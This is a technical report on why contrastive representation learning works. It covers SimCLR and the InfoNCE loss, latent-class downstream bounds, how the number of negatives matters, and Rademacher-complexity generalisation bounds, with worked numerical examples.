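# Why contrastive learning works: PAC-Bayes, mutual information, spectral clustering and gradient dynamics

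## What is contrastive learning, and what must a theory of it explain?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on data without labels. The network, called an encoder, maps each input (a photograph, a sentence, a stretch of speech) to a vector of $d$ numbers, called its representation or embedding. Training adjusts the encoder so that it maps two inputs that belong together, a positive pair, to nearby vectors, and maps inputs drawn separately, the negatives, to vectors farther away. Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, trace the idea back at least to the 1990s and describe it as learning by comparing. The method needs only a rule for producing pairs. For images, the usual rule is to alter the same picture twice at random. Each alteration is called an augmentation, and each altered copy is called a view.

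Many multimodal language models use an encoder of this kind, trained to match images with captions, for their visual input. The text-embedding models behind document search still train on the same family of losses, as *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) does in all three of its training stages. It is less clear why the method works. Training only separates one item from another and never refers to classes such as cars or pens. Yet Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* that the trained representations fall into groups that match such classes.

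### One training step of SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the procedure that much of the theory addresses. For a batch of $m = 250$ photographs, the program makes two randomly augmented views of each photograph by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it, which gives 500 views. The encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network), turns each view into 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, turns those into a vector of 128 numbers. The program then divides each vector by its length, so that every view is represented by a point on a sphere of radius one. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

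SimCLR then uses each of the 500 views in turn as the anchor. The anchor's positive is the other view of the same photograph, and its negatives are the remaining 498 views in the batch, so SimCLR needs no separate source of negatives. A softmax converts the anchor's 499 similarities to the other views into probabilities, and the anchor's loss is minus the logarithm of the positive's probability. The program averages the loss over all 500 anchors, adjusts the weights of both networks to lower this average, and draws another batch. Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 to 8,192 photographs; with 8,192, each anchor has 16,382 negatives.

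After training, practitioners discard the projection head and keep the encoder, even though the loss acts on the head's output. They do this because a classifier did more than 10% better on the layer before the head than on the layer after it. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the head removes whatever the augmentations vary. To test this, they added rotation to the augmentations and tried to recover the angle. They recovered it 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output and 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. In *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024) found the same advantage in a far smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In their best setting, accuracy was 72.8% before the head and 66.8% after it. Theorems about the loss therefore constrain a vector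 one or two layers beyond the one people use. Most theory sets this difference aside and writes $f(x)$ for the unit vector that enters the loss, and this report does the same.

### The InfoNCE loss

The loss in the last step is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their speech network had to pick the true continuation of a recording out of a set that also held random snippets. For an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ and $k$ negatives $x_1^-, \dots, x_k^-$, the loss is

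$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier with $k+1$ options, one of which is right. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, notes that the 2018 formula had no temperature $\tau$ and that SimCLR, among others, later included it. At a low temperature, only the negatives closest to the anchor have much influence. If a negative's similarity to the anchor is 0.2 lower than the positive's, it gets 82% of the positive's weight in the softmax at $\tau = 1$, 14% at $\tau = 0.1$, and about one part in 22,000 at $\tau = 0.02$, the value in *Giga-Embeddings*.

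A collapsed encoder, which sends every input to the same point, has learned nothing, and its loss is $\log(k+1)$ at any temperature. Every dot product is 1, so the numerator is $e^{1/\tau}$ and the denominator is $(k+1)e^{1/\tau}$. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar analyse a slightly simplified SimCLR that compares each anchor with its positive and one view from each of the other $m-1$ pairs. With these $m$ candidates, the collapsed encoder's loss is $\log m$, or about 5.52 for a batch of 250 pairs. In the original SimCLR, which has $2m-1$ candidates, it is $\log 499 \approx 6.21$.

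The lowest possible loss is also above zero. The positive's similarity cannot exceed 1, and the average pairwise similarity of 250 unit vectors is at least $-1/249$. Because the loss is convex in the similarities, putting these two limits into the formula gives a lower bound of about 4.52 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.97 at $\tau = 0.2$. Raw loss values are misleading without these reference points. At $\tau = 1$, the CIFAR-10 network of van Elst and Ghoshdastidar placed a random negative closer to the anchor than the positive only 6% of the time, even though its test loss of 4.945 was close to the 5.52 of a useless encoder. At $\tau = 0.2$ the test loss was 2.708, and most of that drop comes from the change of scale.

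Cross-entropy is closely tied to a quantity that recurs throughout the theory, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $Q$ and $P$ over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q(i)\,\log\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the order matters. If $Q$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and $P$ is a fair one, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms); with the coins exchanged it is 0.51. In InfoNCE, take $Q$ to be the true probabilities that each candidate is the positive and $P$ the softmax's. The expected loss is then the uncertainty in $Q$, which no encoder can remove, plus the average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which a better encoder can. In PAC-Bayes theory the same formula measures how far training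 has moved a distribution over network weights away from one fixed beforehand.

### The linear probe

To find out whether a representation is useful, researchers freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its output, using labelled examples. This is the linear probe. With $C$ classes and a weight vector $w_c$ for each, the downstream risk is

$$L_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) = \inf_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{w_y^\top f(x)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{w_c^\top f(x)}}\right],$$

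where $y$ is the correct class of $x$ and $W$ collects the weight vectors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, give this definition for a general loss. Like many before them, they then study a simpler classifier that takes the average representation of each class as that class's weight vector. No fitting is necessary, and since the best $W$ does at least as well, any upper bound on this classifier's loss also holds for the probe.

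SimCLR became well known in 2020 for its probe results. A linear classifier on its features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph-classification benchmark, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start. But SimCLR's encoder was four times as wide as the supervised network, and at equal size it reached 69.3%.

A linear probe can miss information that an embedding contains. When van den Oord and colleagues probed their speech encoder for which of 41 speech sounds was being uttered, a linear classifier got 64.6% right and one with a single hidden layer got 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a fully supervised network. Accuracy at naming objects may also fail to predict performance on other tasks. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pretrained image encoders and then trained them further inside a multimodal language model. More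 pretraining raised accuracy on ImageNet but did not improve the model's answers to questions about images. Many applications use no classifier, and Whiteley treats similarity search, which returns the stored item whose embedding lies closest to a query's, as a primary use of these encoders. The theory deals mostly with classification, so its guarantees may not extend to these other uses.

### Four questions

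Several steps separate a low training loss from an accurate probe, and a theory can explain one of them well without addressing the next.

Training minimises an average over $n$ tuples, each made of an anchor, its positive and its negatives:

$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(f), \qquad L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f)].$$

The quantity on the right is the contrastive risk, the expected loss on a fresh tuple, and $L(f) - \hat L(f)$ is the generalisation gap. The gap would be large if a network with millions of weights memorised which training views belong together, as it might. Whether the training loss predicts the loss on new data is a familiar question in statistical learning theory, but classical bounds assume that the terms of the loss are independent. In SimCLR they are dependent, because every view also serves as a negative for the others in its batch.

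Now suppose the gap is zero. Does a low contrastive risk imply a low downstream risk? Not by itself. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, built an artificial two-class task on which two encoders both attain the lowest possible contrastive loss, 4.939. A linear classifier is right 100% of the time on one and 50% of the time on the other, which is coin-tossing. These are properties of the whole population, so more data would not help. Wang and colleagues proved something similar for any number of negatives, provided $d$ is large enough. If the two views of an item are identical, an encoder can come as near as one likes to the minimum loss while every class average is zero, which leaves a classifier built from class averages with nothing to go on. (A fitted probe might still succeed; the proof does not cover it.)

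The same thing happens in a milder form with real images. Chen and colleagues found that with a single kind of augmentation, the network could identify the positive almost perfectly and still learn poor features. They suspected that it could match crops of the same photograph by their shared colours. In another comparison, a network trained without scaling the vectors to unit length identified the positive 92.1% of the time and scored 57.0% on the ImageNet probe. With unit vectors and $\tau = 0.1$, it identified the positive less often (87.8%) but scored higher on the probe (64.4%).

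A theory should also describe the best encoder, meaning the one that minimises the contrastive risk. Some accounts describe it through mutual information, the average amount that one view reveals about the other. Others describe it as a clustering of the augmentation graph, whose nodes are views and whose edges record how often two views form a pair. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified relative of the InfoNCE loss that rewards agreement between views and forces the features to be uncorrelated. The optimum of this loss keeps the features that change least from one view to the other. An encoder trained on recoloured photographs of faces might retain whether a person is smiling and lose the colour of their hair. Whether that encoder is good depends on the task it is later used for. A description of the optimum also has to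 include how the pairs arise, because Zhang and colleagues construct positive pairs for which the representation aligns every pair perfectly and spreads evenly over the sphere, yet classifies no better than chance.

A theory must also explain which encoder training reaches. Many encoders may minimize the contrastive loss, and a real run may stop short of all of them. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. In the artificial task of Saunshi and colleagues, adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to an otherwise unchanged network raised downstream accuracy from 74.1% to 89.5%, while the contrastive loss barely moved, from 5.039 to 5.040. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which, once the training pairs violate a certain diversity condition,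 no amount of data lets the contrastive objective recover the underlying geometry unless the architecture adds constraints. Theories that follow gradient descent step by step address this question directly, but for networks much simpler than a ResNet-50.

### A four-view example

The theories are easier to compare on an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are only four views, all equally likely, in two classes, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The table gives the probability of each positive partner given the first view in the pair.

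| First view | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

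## Why should a low contrastive loss lead to accurate classification?

Contrastive training uses no labels, so a theorem that connects it to classification needs an assumption about how positive pairs relate to classes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar et al., 2019) assumes that both members of a positive pair come from the same unobserved category, called a latent class, and that the task after training is to tell those same classes apart. Most later work either adopts these assumptions or tries to weaken them.

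### The latent-class model

Each latent class $c$ occurs with probability $\rho(c)$ and has its own distribution $D_c$ over inputs. For the class "dog", $D_c$ puts most of its probability on photographs of dogs. Classes may overlap, so a photograph of a dog beside a tree can come from "dog" or "tree".

Each training tuple uses $k+1$ classes drawn independently from $\rho$, one class $c^+$ for the positive pair and classes $c_1^-, \dots, c_k^-$ for the negatives. The inputs $x$ and $x^+$ are independent samples from $D_{c^+}$, and each negative $x_j^-$ is a sample from $D_{c_j^-}$. The encoder receives the inputs but not the classes.

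The hardest condition to satisfy is that $x$ and $x^+$ are independent given their class. Two random photographs of dogs satisfy it, but two crops of one photograph do not, because they share a particular dog, background and light. The four-view example also fails the condition if its latent classes are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, because a partner drawn independently from the class of view 1 would be view 1 or view 2 with probability 0.5 each, and never view 3 or 4.

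Classes may overlap, so a different choice of latent classes does reproduce the four-view table exactly. The classes are all six pairs of views, with probability 0.4 for {1, 2}, 0.4 for {3, 4} and 0.05 for each of the four mixed pairs, and each class produces its two views equally often. Theorems about the model then apply, but they concern an average over tasks built from these six classes, and only 48% of the two-class tasks separate {1, 2} from {3, 4}.

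### The inequality for one negative

With one negative and $\tau = 1$, the InfoNCE loss is $\log(1+e^{-v})$, where $v = f(x)^\top\big(f(x^+) - f(x^-)\big)$ is the margin. Arora and colleagues divide it by $\log 2$, so that the rescaled loss $\ell(v)$ satisfies $\ell(0) = 1$. Their proof also covers the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-v)$, which is also 1 at $v = 0$.

Write $\mu_c$ for the average of $f(x)$ over class $c$; these averages are the weight vectors of the mean classifier. Let $L^{\mu}_{\mathrm{sup}}(f)$ be that classifier's average loss over two-class tasks, with both classes drawn from $\rho$, and let $p_{\mathrm{col}}$ be the collision probability, here the chance that $c^+ = c^-$. Then every encoder satisfies

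$$L^{\mu}_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{L(f) - p_{\mathrm{col}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{col}}}.$$

The proof is short. Fix the anchor and the two classes, and average over the positive and the negative. The loss is convex, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top(f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big)\,\big|\,x, c^+, c^-\big] \;\ge\; \ell\big(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+} - \mu_{c^-})\big).$$

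If the two classes differ, the right-hand side is the mean classifier's loss on $x$ for distinguishing $c^+$ from $c^-$. If they are the same, the two means cancel and the right-hand side is $\ell(0) = 1$. Averaging over anchors and classes gives $L(f) \ge (1-p_{\mathrm{col}})\,L^{\mu}_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) + p_{\mathrm{col}}$, which rearranges to the claim. The contrastive loss is, in effect, the loss of a classifier that uses one random example as the template for each class, and replacing that example with the class average cannot raise the loss.

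The proof uses conditional independence at the Jensen step. If $x^+$ is a second view of the same photograph, averaging over $x^+$ gives the mean of that photograph's views instead of $\mu_{c^+}$, and the proof bounds the loss for recognising individual photographs. *Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces conditional independence with a condition about overlapping augmentations. The next step in the proof, interpreting the right-hand side as a downstream loss, requires the latent classes to be the classes of the downstream task. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture or on how the encoder was trained.

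With ten equally likely classes, $p_{\mathrm{col}} = 0.1$. A collapsed encoder has $L = 1$, and the bound is also 1, the same loss as guessing at random between two classes. A contrastive risk of 0.4 guarantees a downstream loss of at most 0.33, and a risk of 0.1, the lowest possible, guarantees a loss of zero. For an encoder trained on a finite sample, Arora and colleagues add a Rademacher complexity term to account for the generalisation gap.

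The inequality does not hold in reverse. Arora and colleagues construct an encoder that lets a linear classifier separate two classes perfectly but has a higher contrastive risk than an encoder that maps every input to zero. One cause is variation within a class, which can raise the contrastive risk even though a classifier would ignore it. When the negative sample comes from the anchor's class, the expected loss is at least 1, and it can exceed 1 by an amount proportional to the class's spread.

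### Collisions with many negatives

With $k$ negatives and $C$ equally likely classes, the chance of at least one collision is

$$p_{\mathrm{col}} = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)^k.$$

For ten classes, $p_{\mathrm{col}}$ is 0.10 at $k = 1$, 0.61 at $k = 9$ and 0.97 at $k = 32$. At $k = 249$, the number of negatives in a simplified SimCLR batch of 250 pairs, it is only $4 \times 10^{-12}$ below 1. The bound for $k$ negatives still takes the contrastive risk, subtracts the part that collisions make unavoidable, and divides the result by $1 - p_{\mathrm{col}}$. At $k = 249$, this division multiplies the numerator by about 250 billion, so the bound is vacuous for any realistic encoder.

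Yet practitioners get good results in this regime. In *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, Nozawa and Sato (2021) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with between 32 and 512 candidates per anchor, and probe accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.7%. Their initial learning rate grew with the number of candidates, so the gain may not come from the negatives alone, but a large drop in quality would still have been noticeable.

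Arora and colleagues had expected collisions to do harm, and gave an example of how they could. Each class has two inputs, which the encoder places at distances $1.5r$ and $0.5r$ along an axis reserved for that class. This separates the classes perfectly. But suppose the anchor and a colliding negative are both at $1.5r$ while the positive is at $0.5r$. The hinge loss is then $1 + 1.5r^2$. If $r$ is large and collisions are frequent, the average loss exceeds 1, the loss of an encoder that maps everything to zero. Minimising the contrastive risk over just these two encoders then selects the one that maps everything to zero, which cannot distinguish the classes.

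### The 2019 experiments

To match their model, Arora and colleagues built positive pairs by drawing two items with the same label. They used CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and Wiki-3029, which they assembled by taking 200 sentences from each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles and treating each article as a class.

On Wiki-3029, the mean classifier on the contrastive encoder reached 97.7% accuracy on two-class tasks and 87.4% on ten-class tasks, compared with 97.7% and 87.2% on a supervised encoder. The contrastive encoder did worse on photographs, reaching 92.0% with two classes and 79.4% with five, while the supervised encoder reached 95.9% and 89.8%. On all 100 photograph classes at once, which the theorem does not cover, even a fitted linear classifier on the contrastive encoder reached only 36.9%, while the mean classifier on the supervised encoder reached 69.9%.

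These runs used four negatives for the photographs and eight for the text, so collisions were rare, occurring in about 4% of tuples in CIFAR-100 and 0.3% in Wiki-3029. The results therefore support the theory where its guarantee is strong. They are weaker evidence about SimCLR, which builds its pairs without labels.

Another experiment is relevant to the Jensen step. If using single examples as templates makes contrastive training less effective, averaging several should help. Arora and colleagues replaced the positive and the negative each with the mean of $b$ examples from its class, and proved that the resulting bound is at least as tight. Raising $b$ from 2 to 10 increased two-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.1% to 89.7%. On film reviews, their method with blocks of ten reached 89.7%, against 86.7% for Quick Thoughts, an established sentence-embedding method that they ran with the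 same architecture.

### Do more negatives hurt?

Several groups tried to reconcile the theory with practice by changing how the bound depends on $k$. Nozawa and Sato's bound divides by $p_{\mathrm{cov}}$ instead of $1 - p_{\mathrm{col}}$, where $p_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the probability that $k+1$ random class draws include all $C$ classes (the coupon collector's problem). As $k$ grows, $p_{\mathrm{cov}}$ approaches 1, and it is already 0.72 for ten classes and 32 negatives.

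When $k + 1 < C$, the samples cannot cover every class and the bound is infinite. Yet SimCLR learns useful features on ImageNet even with its smallest batch, which gives 510 negatives for 1,000 classes. Nozawa and Sato also allowed positives made by augmentation, which required a correction for the distance between a photograph's average view and its class average. On CIFAR-10 this correction was about 1.2 nats and hardly changed with $k$.

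*Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Ash, Goel et al., 2021) combines coverage and collision in one bound that holds for every number of negatives $k$. As $k$ grows, the factor multiplying the contrastive risk first falls, because the negatives cover more classes, and then rises, because collisions outweigh the gain in coverage. With $C$ classes, the factor is smallest near $k = 1/(\log C - \log(C-1))$, which is about 9.5 for ten classes and 99.5 for a hundred, so the best number of negatives would be roughly the number of classes.

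Ash and colleagues compared two encoders to show that this trade-off is more than a feature of the bound. One merges the classes in pairs, while the other separates them all but has slight scatter within each. With very few negatives, the merging encoder has the lower contrastive loss because a tuple seldom contains examples from both classes in a merged pair. With more negatives, the better encoder, which separates the classes, has the lower loss. With extremely many, its scatter raises the loss on collisions, so the merging encoder again has the lower loss.

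Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, avoided the multiplying factor altogether. Both losses have the form of a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the two can be compared directly. For unit vectors, $\tau = 1$ and equally likely classes, their result is

$$L(f) + \log\frac{Ck}{(k+1)^2} - 0.87 \;\le\; L^{\mu}_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) \;\le\; L(f) + \log\frac{C}{k} + 0.87,$$

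where $L^{\mu}_{\mathrm{sup}}$ is now the mean classifier's loss on all $C$ classes at once, in nats, and 0.87 is $2\log\cosh 1$. The surrogate gap, the difference between the contrastive risk and the downstream loss, therefore lies in a band whose width shrinks from 3.12 at $k = 1$ towards 1.74 as $k$ grows. It never closes.

Bao and colleagues also rewrote the earlier bounds for this setting, so all four can be compared on one encoder. The table compares them for ten classes and the best possible encoder, which puts each class at a single point and the ten points as far apart as possible. This encoder's true downstream loss is 1.38, and a collapsed encoder's would be $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. In the table, $N$ is the number of collisions in a tuple and $H$ is the harmonic sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{C-1}$.

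| Source | Upper bound on the downstream loss | Value at $k = 9$ | Value at $k = 249$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | $\dfrac{L - \mathbb{E}\log(1+N)}{(1-p_{\mathrm{col}})\,p_{\mathrm{cov}}}$ | 7,000 | $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Nozawa and Sato | $\dfrac{2L - \mathbb{E}\log(1+N)}{p_{\mathrm{cov}}}$ | 6,900 | 6.0 |
| Ash and colleagues | $\dfrac{2}{1-p_{\mathrm{col}}}\left\lceil\dfrac{2(C-1)H}{k}\right\rceil\big(L - \mathbb{E}\log(1+N)\big)$ | 30 | $6.8 \times 10^{11}$ |
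| Bao and colleagues | $L + \log\dfrac{C}{k} + 0.87$ | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Only the last bound is of the right size, and even it is barely lower for a perfect encoder than for a useless one. At $k = 249$, its exact value is 2.25 for the perfect encoder and 2.30 for a collapsed one.

In *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022) pointed out that a loose upper bound cannot settle whether performance declines, and studied the minimiser of the contrastive risk directly. They assumed that the latent classes do not overlap and are equally likely, and that representations have unit length. They first showed that moving all members of a class to one suitably chosen point never raises the risk. They then used convexity to show that making the cosines between all pairs of class points equal does not raise it either. The smallest cosine that every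 pair of $C$ points can share is $-1/(C-1)$.

The best encoder therefore maps each class to its own corner of a regular simplex. For ten classes, any two corners are about 96° apart. This encoder is optimal for every $k$, so in this setting adding negatives doesn't change it or its downstream loss.

Awasthi and colleagues conjectured that, when classes differ in frequency, more negatives never raise the downstream loss of the optimum. In their simulations, 22 of 28 curves fell steadily with $k$. They attributed the other six to numerical imprecision, so the conjecture has support, but the exceptions are not fully explained. Their theorem also rules out the earlier examples as evidence about the optimum, because those examples compare two chosen encoders, neither of which need be the best available, and rely on vectors of unequal length.

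Real training may not reach the optimum, and the evidence on how $k$ then affects accuracy conflicts. Three groups built positive pairs from CIFAR-10 labels and varied $k$. Awasthi and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising from 1 negative to 512. Bao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as $k$ grew, although the downstream loss did not get significantly worse. Ash and colleagues varied $k$ and the batch size separately and found higher accuracy with smaller batches.

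On Wiki-3029, Ash and colleagues found that accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives, peaked, and then declined slightly. The peak came at a larger $k$ when there were more classes. Bao and colleagues used the same dataset with a different text encoder and found that accuracy rose or leveled off as $k$ grew. When Ash and colleagues used the labels to remove colliding negatives, accuracy improved by 1.5% with 200 classes and 1,000 negatives. Collisions therefore reduce accuracy in practice, but much less than the exponential decline in the early bounds would suggest.

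### How close is contrastive training to supervised training?

Removing every colliding negative turns the contrastive loss into a supervised one, called the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) compare the two losses in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, using a variant of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator. For a given anchor, let $A$ be the sum of the exponentiated similarities to other images of its own class, and $B$ the sum over images of all other classes. The self-supervised loss contains $\log(A+B)$ where the supervised loss contains $\log B$, so they differ by $\log(1 + A/B)$.

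A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at $\tau = 1$ no term in $A$ can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as large as a term in $B$. In a balanced dataset $B$ has at least $C-1$ times as many terms. Hence

$$0 \;\le\; L_{\text{self-supervised}}(f) - L_{\text{negatives-only}}(f) \;\le\; \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right).$$

The limit is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.072 for a hundred and 0.0074 for a thousand. The proof does not assume a latent-class model, conditional independence or anything about the architecture. Luthra and colleagues also show that, when $d \ge C-1$, the minimiser of the supervised loss is the same simplex that Awasthi and colleagues found.

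The bound holds for any labelling with classes of equal size, including one that assigns labels at random. The contrastive loss is therefore close to many supervised losses at once, and no encoder can form a simplex for all of them. The bound alone does not guarantee that contrastive training finds the classes.

A loss near the minimum is also weak evidence of accurate classification at $\tau = 1$. With 100 classes, the cosine between different classes is −0.01 at the optimum. Suppose an encoder maps all views of an image together but scatters the images over the sphere without regard to class. Its cosines between images average about zero, and its supervised loss is only 0.01 to 0.02 above the minimum. A lower temperature would enlarge that difference, but it also replaces $e^2$ with $e^{2/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.2$ the limit for 100 classes becomes 5.4, which is more than the entire difference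 in loss (5.05) between a collapsed encoder and the best one.

The experiments are consistent with this reading. Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR with the modified loss on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The difference between the two losses shrank as they added classes and stayed within the bound throughout training. They then trained a second encoder on the supervised loss. Both encoders ended with similar values of that loss, but the supervised one classified more accurately. With 100 labelled examples per class, a linear probe reached 86.3% accuracy on the self-supervised encoder and 95.6% on the supervised one for CIFAR-10, 61.7% and 73.7% for CIFAR-100, and 72.9% and 81.3% for mini-ImageNet.

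The self-supervised encoder classifies fairly accurately even though it does not gather each class at a point. To explain this, Luthra and colleagues proposed measuring the variance of a class along the line joining two class means, divided by the squared distance between the means. When this ratio is small and there are enough labelled examples to locate the means, a classifier that assigns inputs to the nearest mean makes few errors, even if the class is widely spread in other directions. In their runs, self-supervised training cut the ratio about tenfold but reduced the overall spread only modestly. Their error bound is still weak in absolute terms. For two-class tasks with 500 labelled examples per class, it guarantees an error below 45%, where guessing gives 50%.

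Even when the two losses are close, the representations might be quite different, as Luthra and colleagues acknowledged. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) trains both versions from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations. It proves lower bounds, at every epoch, on how well the two encoders' patterns of similarities among inputs agree. Both the guaranteed and the measured agreement grow with the number of classes and the temperature. However, a second measure of the distance between the two models can grow exponentially during training.

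## How much data does contrastive learning need?

The inequalities in the last section start from the contrastive risk $L(f)$, but in training we only observe $\hat L(f)$, the average loss on $n$ tuples. For an encoder fixed in advance, the two differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, because $\hat L(f)$ averages $n$ independent losses with expectation $L(f)$. This argument doesn't apply to a trained encoder, which is chosen because its loss on those same $n$ tuples is low. The standard remedy is to bound the gap for every encoder that training could have picked.

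### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how much freedom a class $\mathcal F$ of encoders gives to this kind of selection. For each training tuple $z_i$, toss a fair coin and set $\epsilon_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$. The complexity of the losses is then

$$\mathfrak R = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i\,\ell(f; z_i)\right].$$

The complexity is large if, for any outcome of the coin flips, some encoder has a high loss on the examples that get heads and a low loss on those that get tails. If the class contains only one encoder, the complexity is zero because the signs cancel on average. If the class can produce any pattern of losses between 0 and $B$, some encoder has loss $B$ on every example with heads and 0 on every example with tails, so the complexity is $B/2$.

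Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, apply a standard theorem. If the tuples are independent and the losses lie between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every encoder in the class satisfies

$$L(f) \;\le\; \hat L(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The random signs come from an imaginary second sample of $n$ fresh tuples, whose average loss replaces $L(f)$. Swapping the $i$-th training tuple with the $i$-th fresh one flips the sign of the difference between their losses but leaves all probabilities unchanged, so we can give each difference a random sign. Separating the training losses from the fresh losses then gives two copies of $\mathfrak R$.

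The last term allows for an unlucky sample and is usually small. With unit vectors and $\tau = 1$, the losses span less than 4 nats, so the term is about 0.07 for 50,000 tuples and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound therefore depends mainly on $\mathfrak R$. For a class that can produce any pattern of losses, $2\mathfrak R$ equals $B$ and the bound is vacuous.

### Where the factor of k came from

The InfoNCE loss depends on the encoder only through the $k$ margins $v_j = f(x)^\top\big(f(x^+) - f(x_j^-)\big)$. Bounding $\mathfrak R$ first requires a bound on how much the loss can change when the representations change a little. Arora and colleagues measured the change in the margins by its Euclidean length. The anchor and the positive appear in all $k$ margins, so a small shift in $f(x)$ can change every margin by $\varepsilon$, for a total length of $\sqrt k\,\varepsilon$. The complexity term also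 sums over all $k$ negatives, which adds a second factor of $\sqrt k$. Together, the two factors give a gap of order $k\sqrt{d/n}$.

MoCo, a method for training image models, used 65,536 negatives per anchor. Lei and colleagues calculate that the earlier bound would need at least $65{,}536^2\, d$ tuples to be useful in that case, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $d = 128$, that is about 550 billion tuples.

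They removed the factor by measuring the largest change in any single margin. The derivative of the loss with respect to $v_j$ is minus the softmax weight of the $j$-th negative, and these weights sum to less than 1. So if no margin moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the loss moves by at most $\varepsilon$, however many margins there are. To approximate the loss on $n$ tuples, we therefore only need to approximate a single-negative margin on the $nk$ triples (anchor, positive, one negative) that the tuples contain. Covering numbers make this precise by counting how many functions are needed for every function in the class to be within $\varepsilon$ of one of them on the sample. The complexity of the single margin on $nk$ triples is of order $\sqrt{d/(nk)}$, and converting back to tuples multiplies it by $\sqrt k$, which gives $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $k$ left only inside logarithms.

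This bound can also depend on $k$ indirectly, through the size of the inputs, because it involves the largest input among all the negatives, which tends to grow with $k$. Whiteley derived a continuity bound that averages over the negatives instead. By the law of large numbers, the average stabilizes as $k$ increases, so the complexity does too.

Lei and colleagues also proved a faster rate, of order $d/n$, for encoders whose training loss is close to zero. InfoNCE with unit vectors seldom meets this condition, because its lowest possible loss is well above zero unless the temperature is low.

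Neither bound explains why many negatives help in practice, because neither improves as $k$ grows. The first worsens quickly and the second very slowly. As with the downstream bounds, this does not prove that extra negatives do harm.

### Reusing the same data points

All these bounds assume independent tuples, but in practice tuples are drawn from a fixed pool of data, so the same photograph appears in many of them. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (Nong and Ledent, 2025) studies the supervised case, where labels determine which points can be positives and which can be negatives. The pool has $N$ labelled points.

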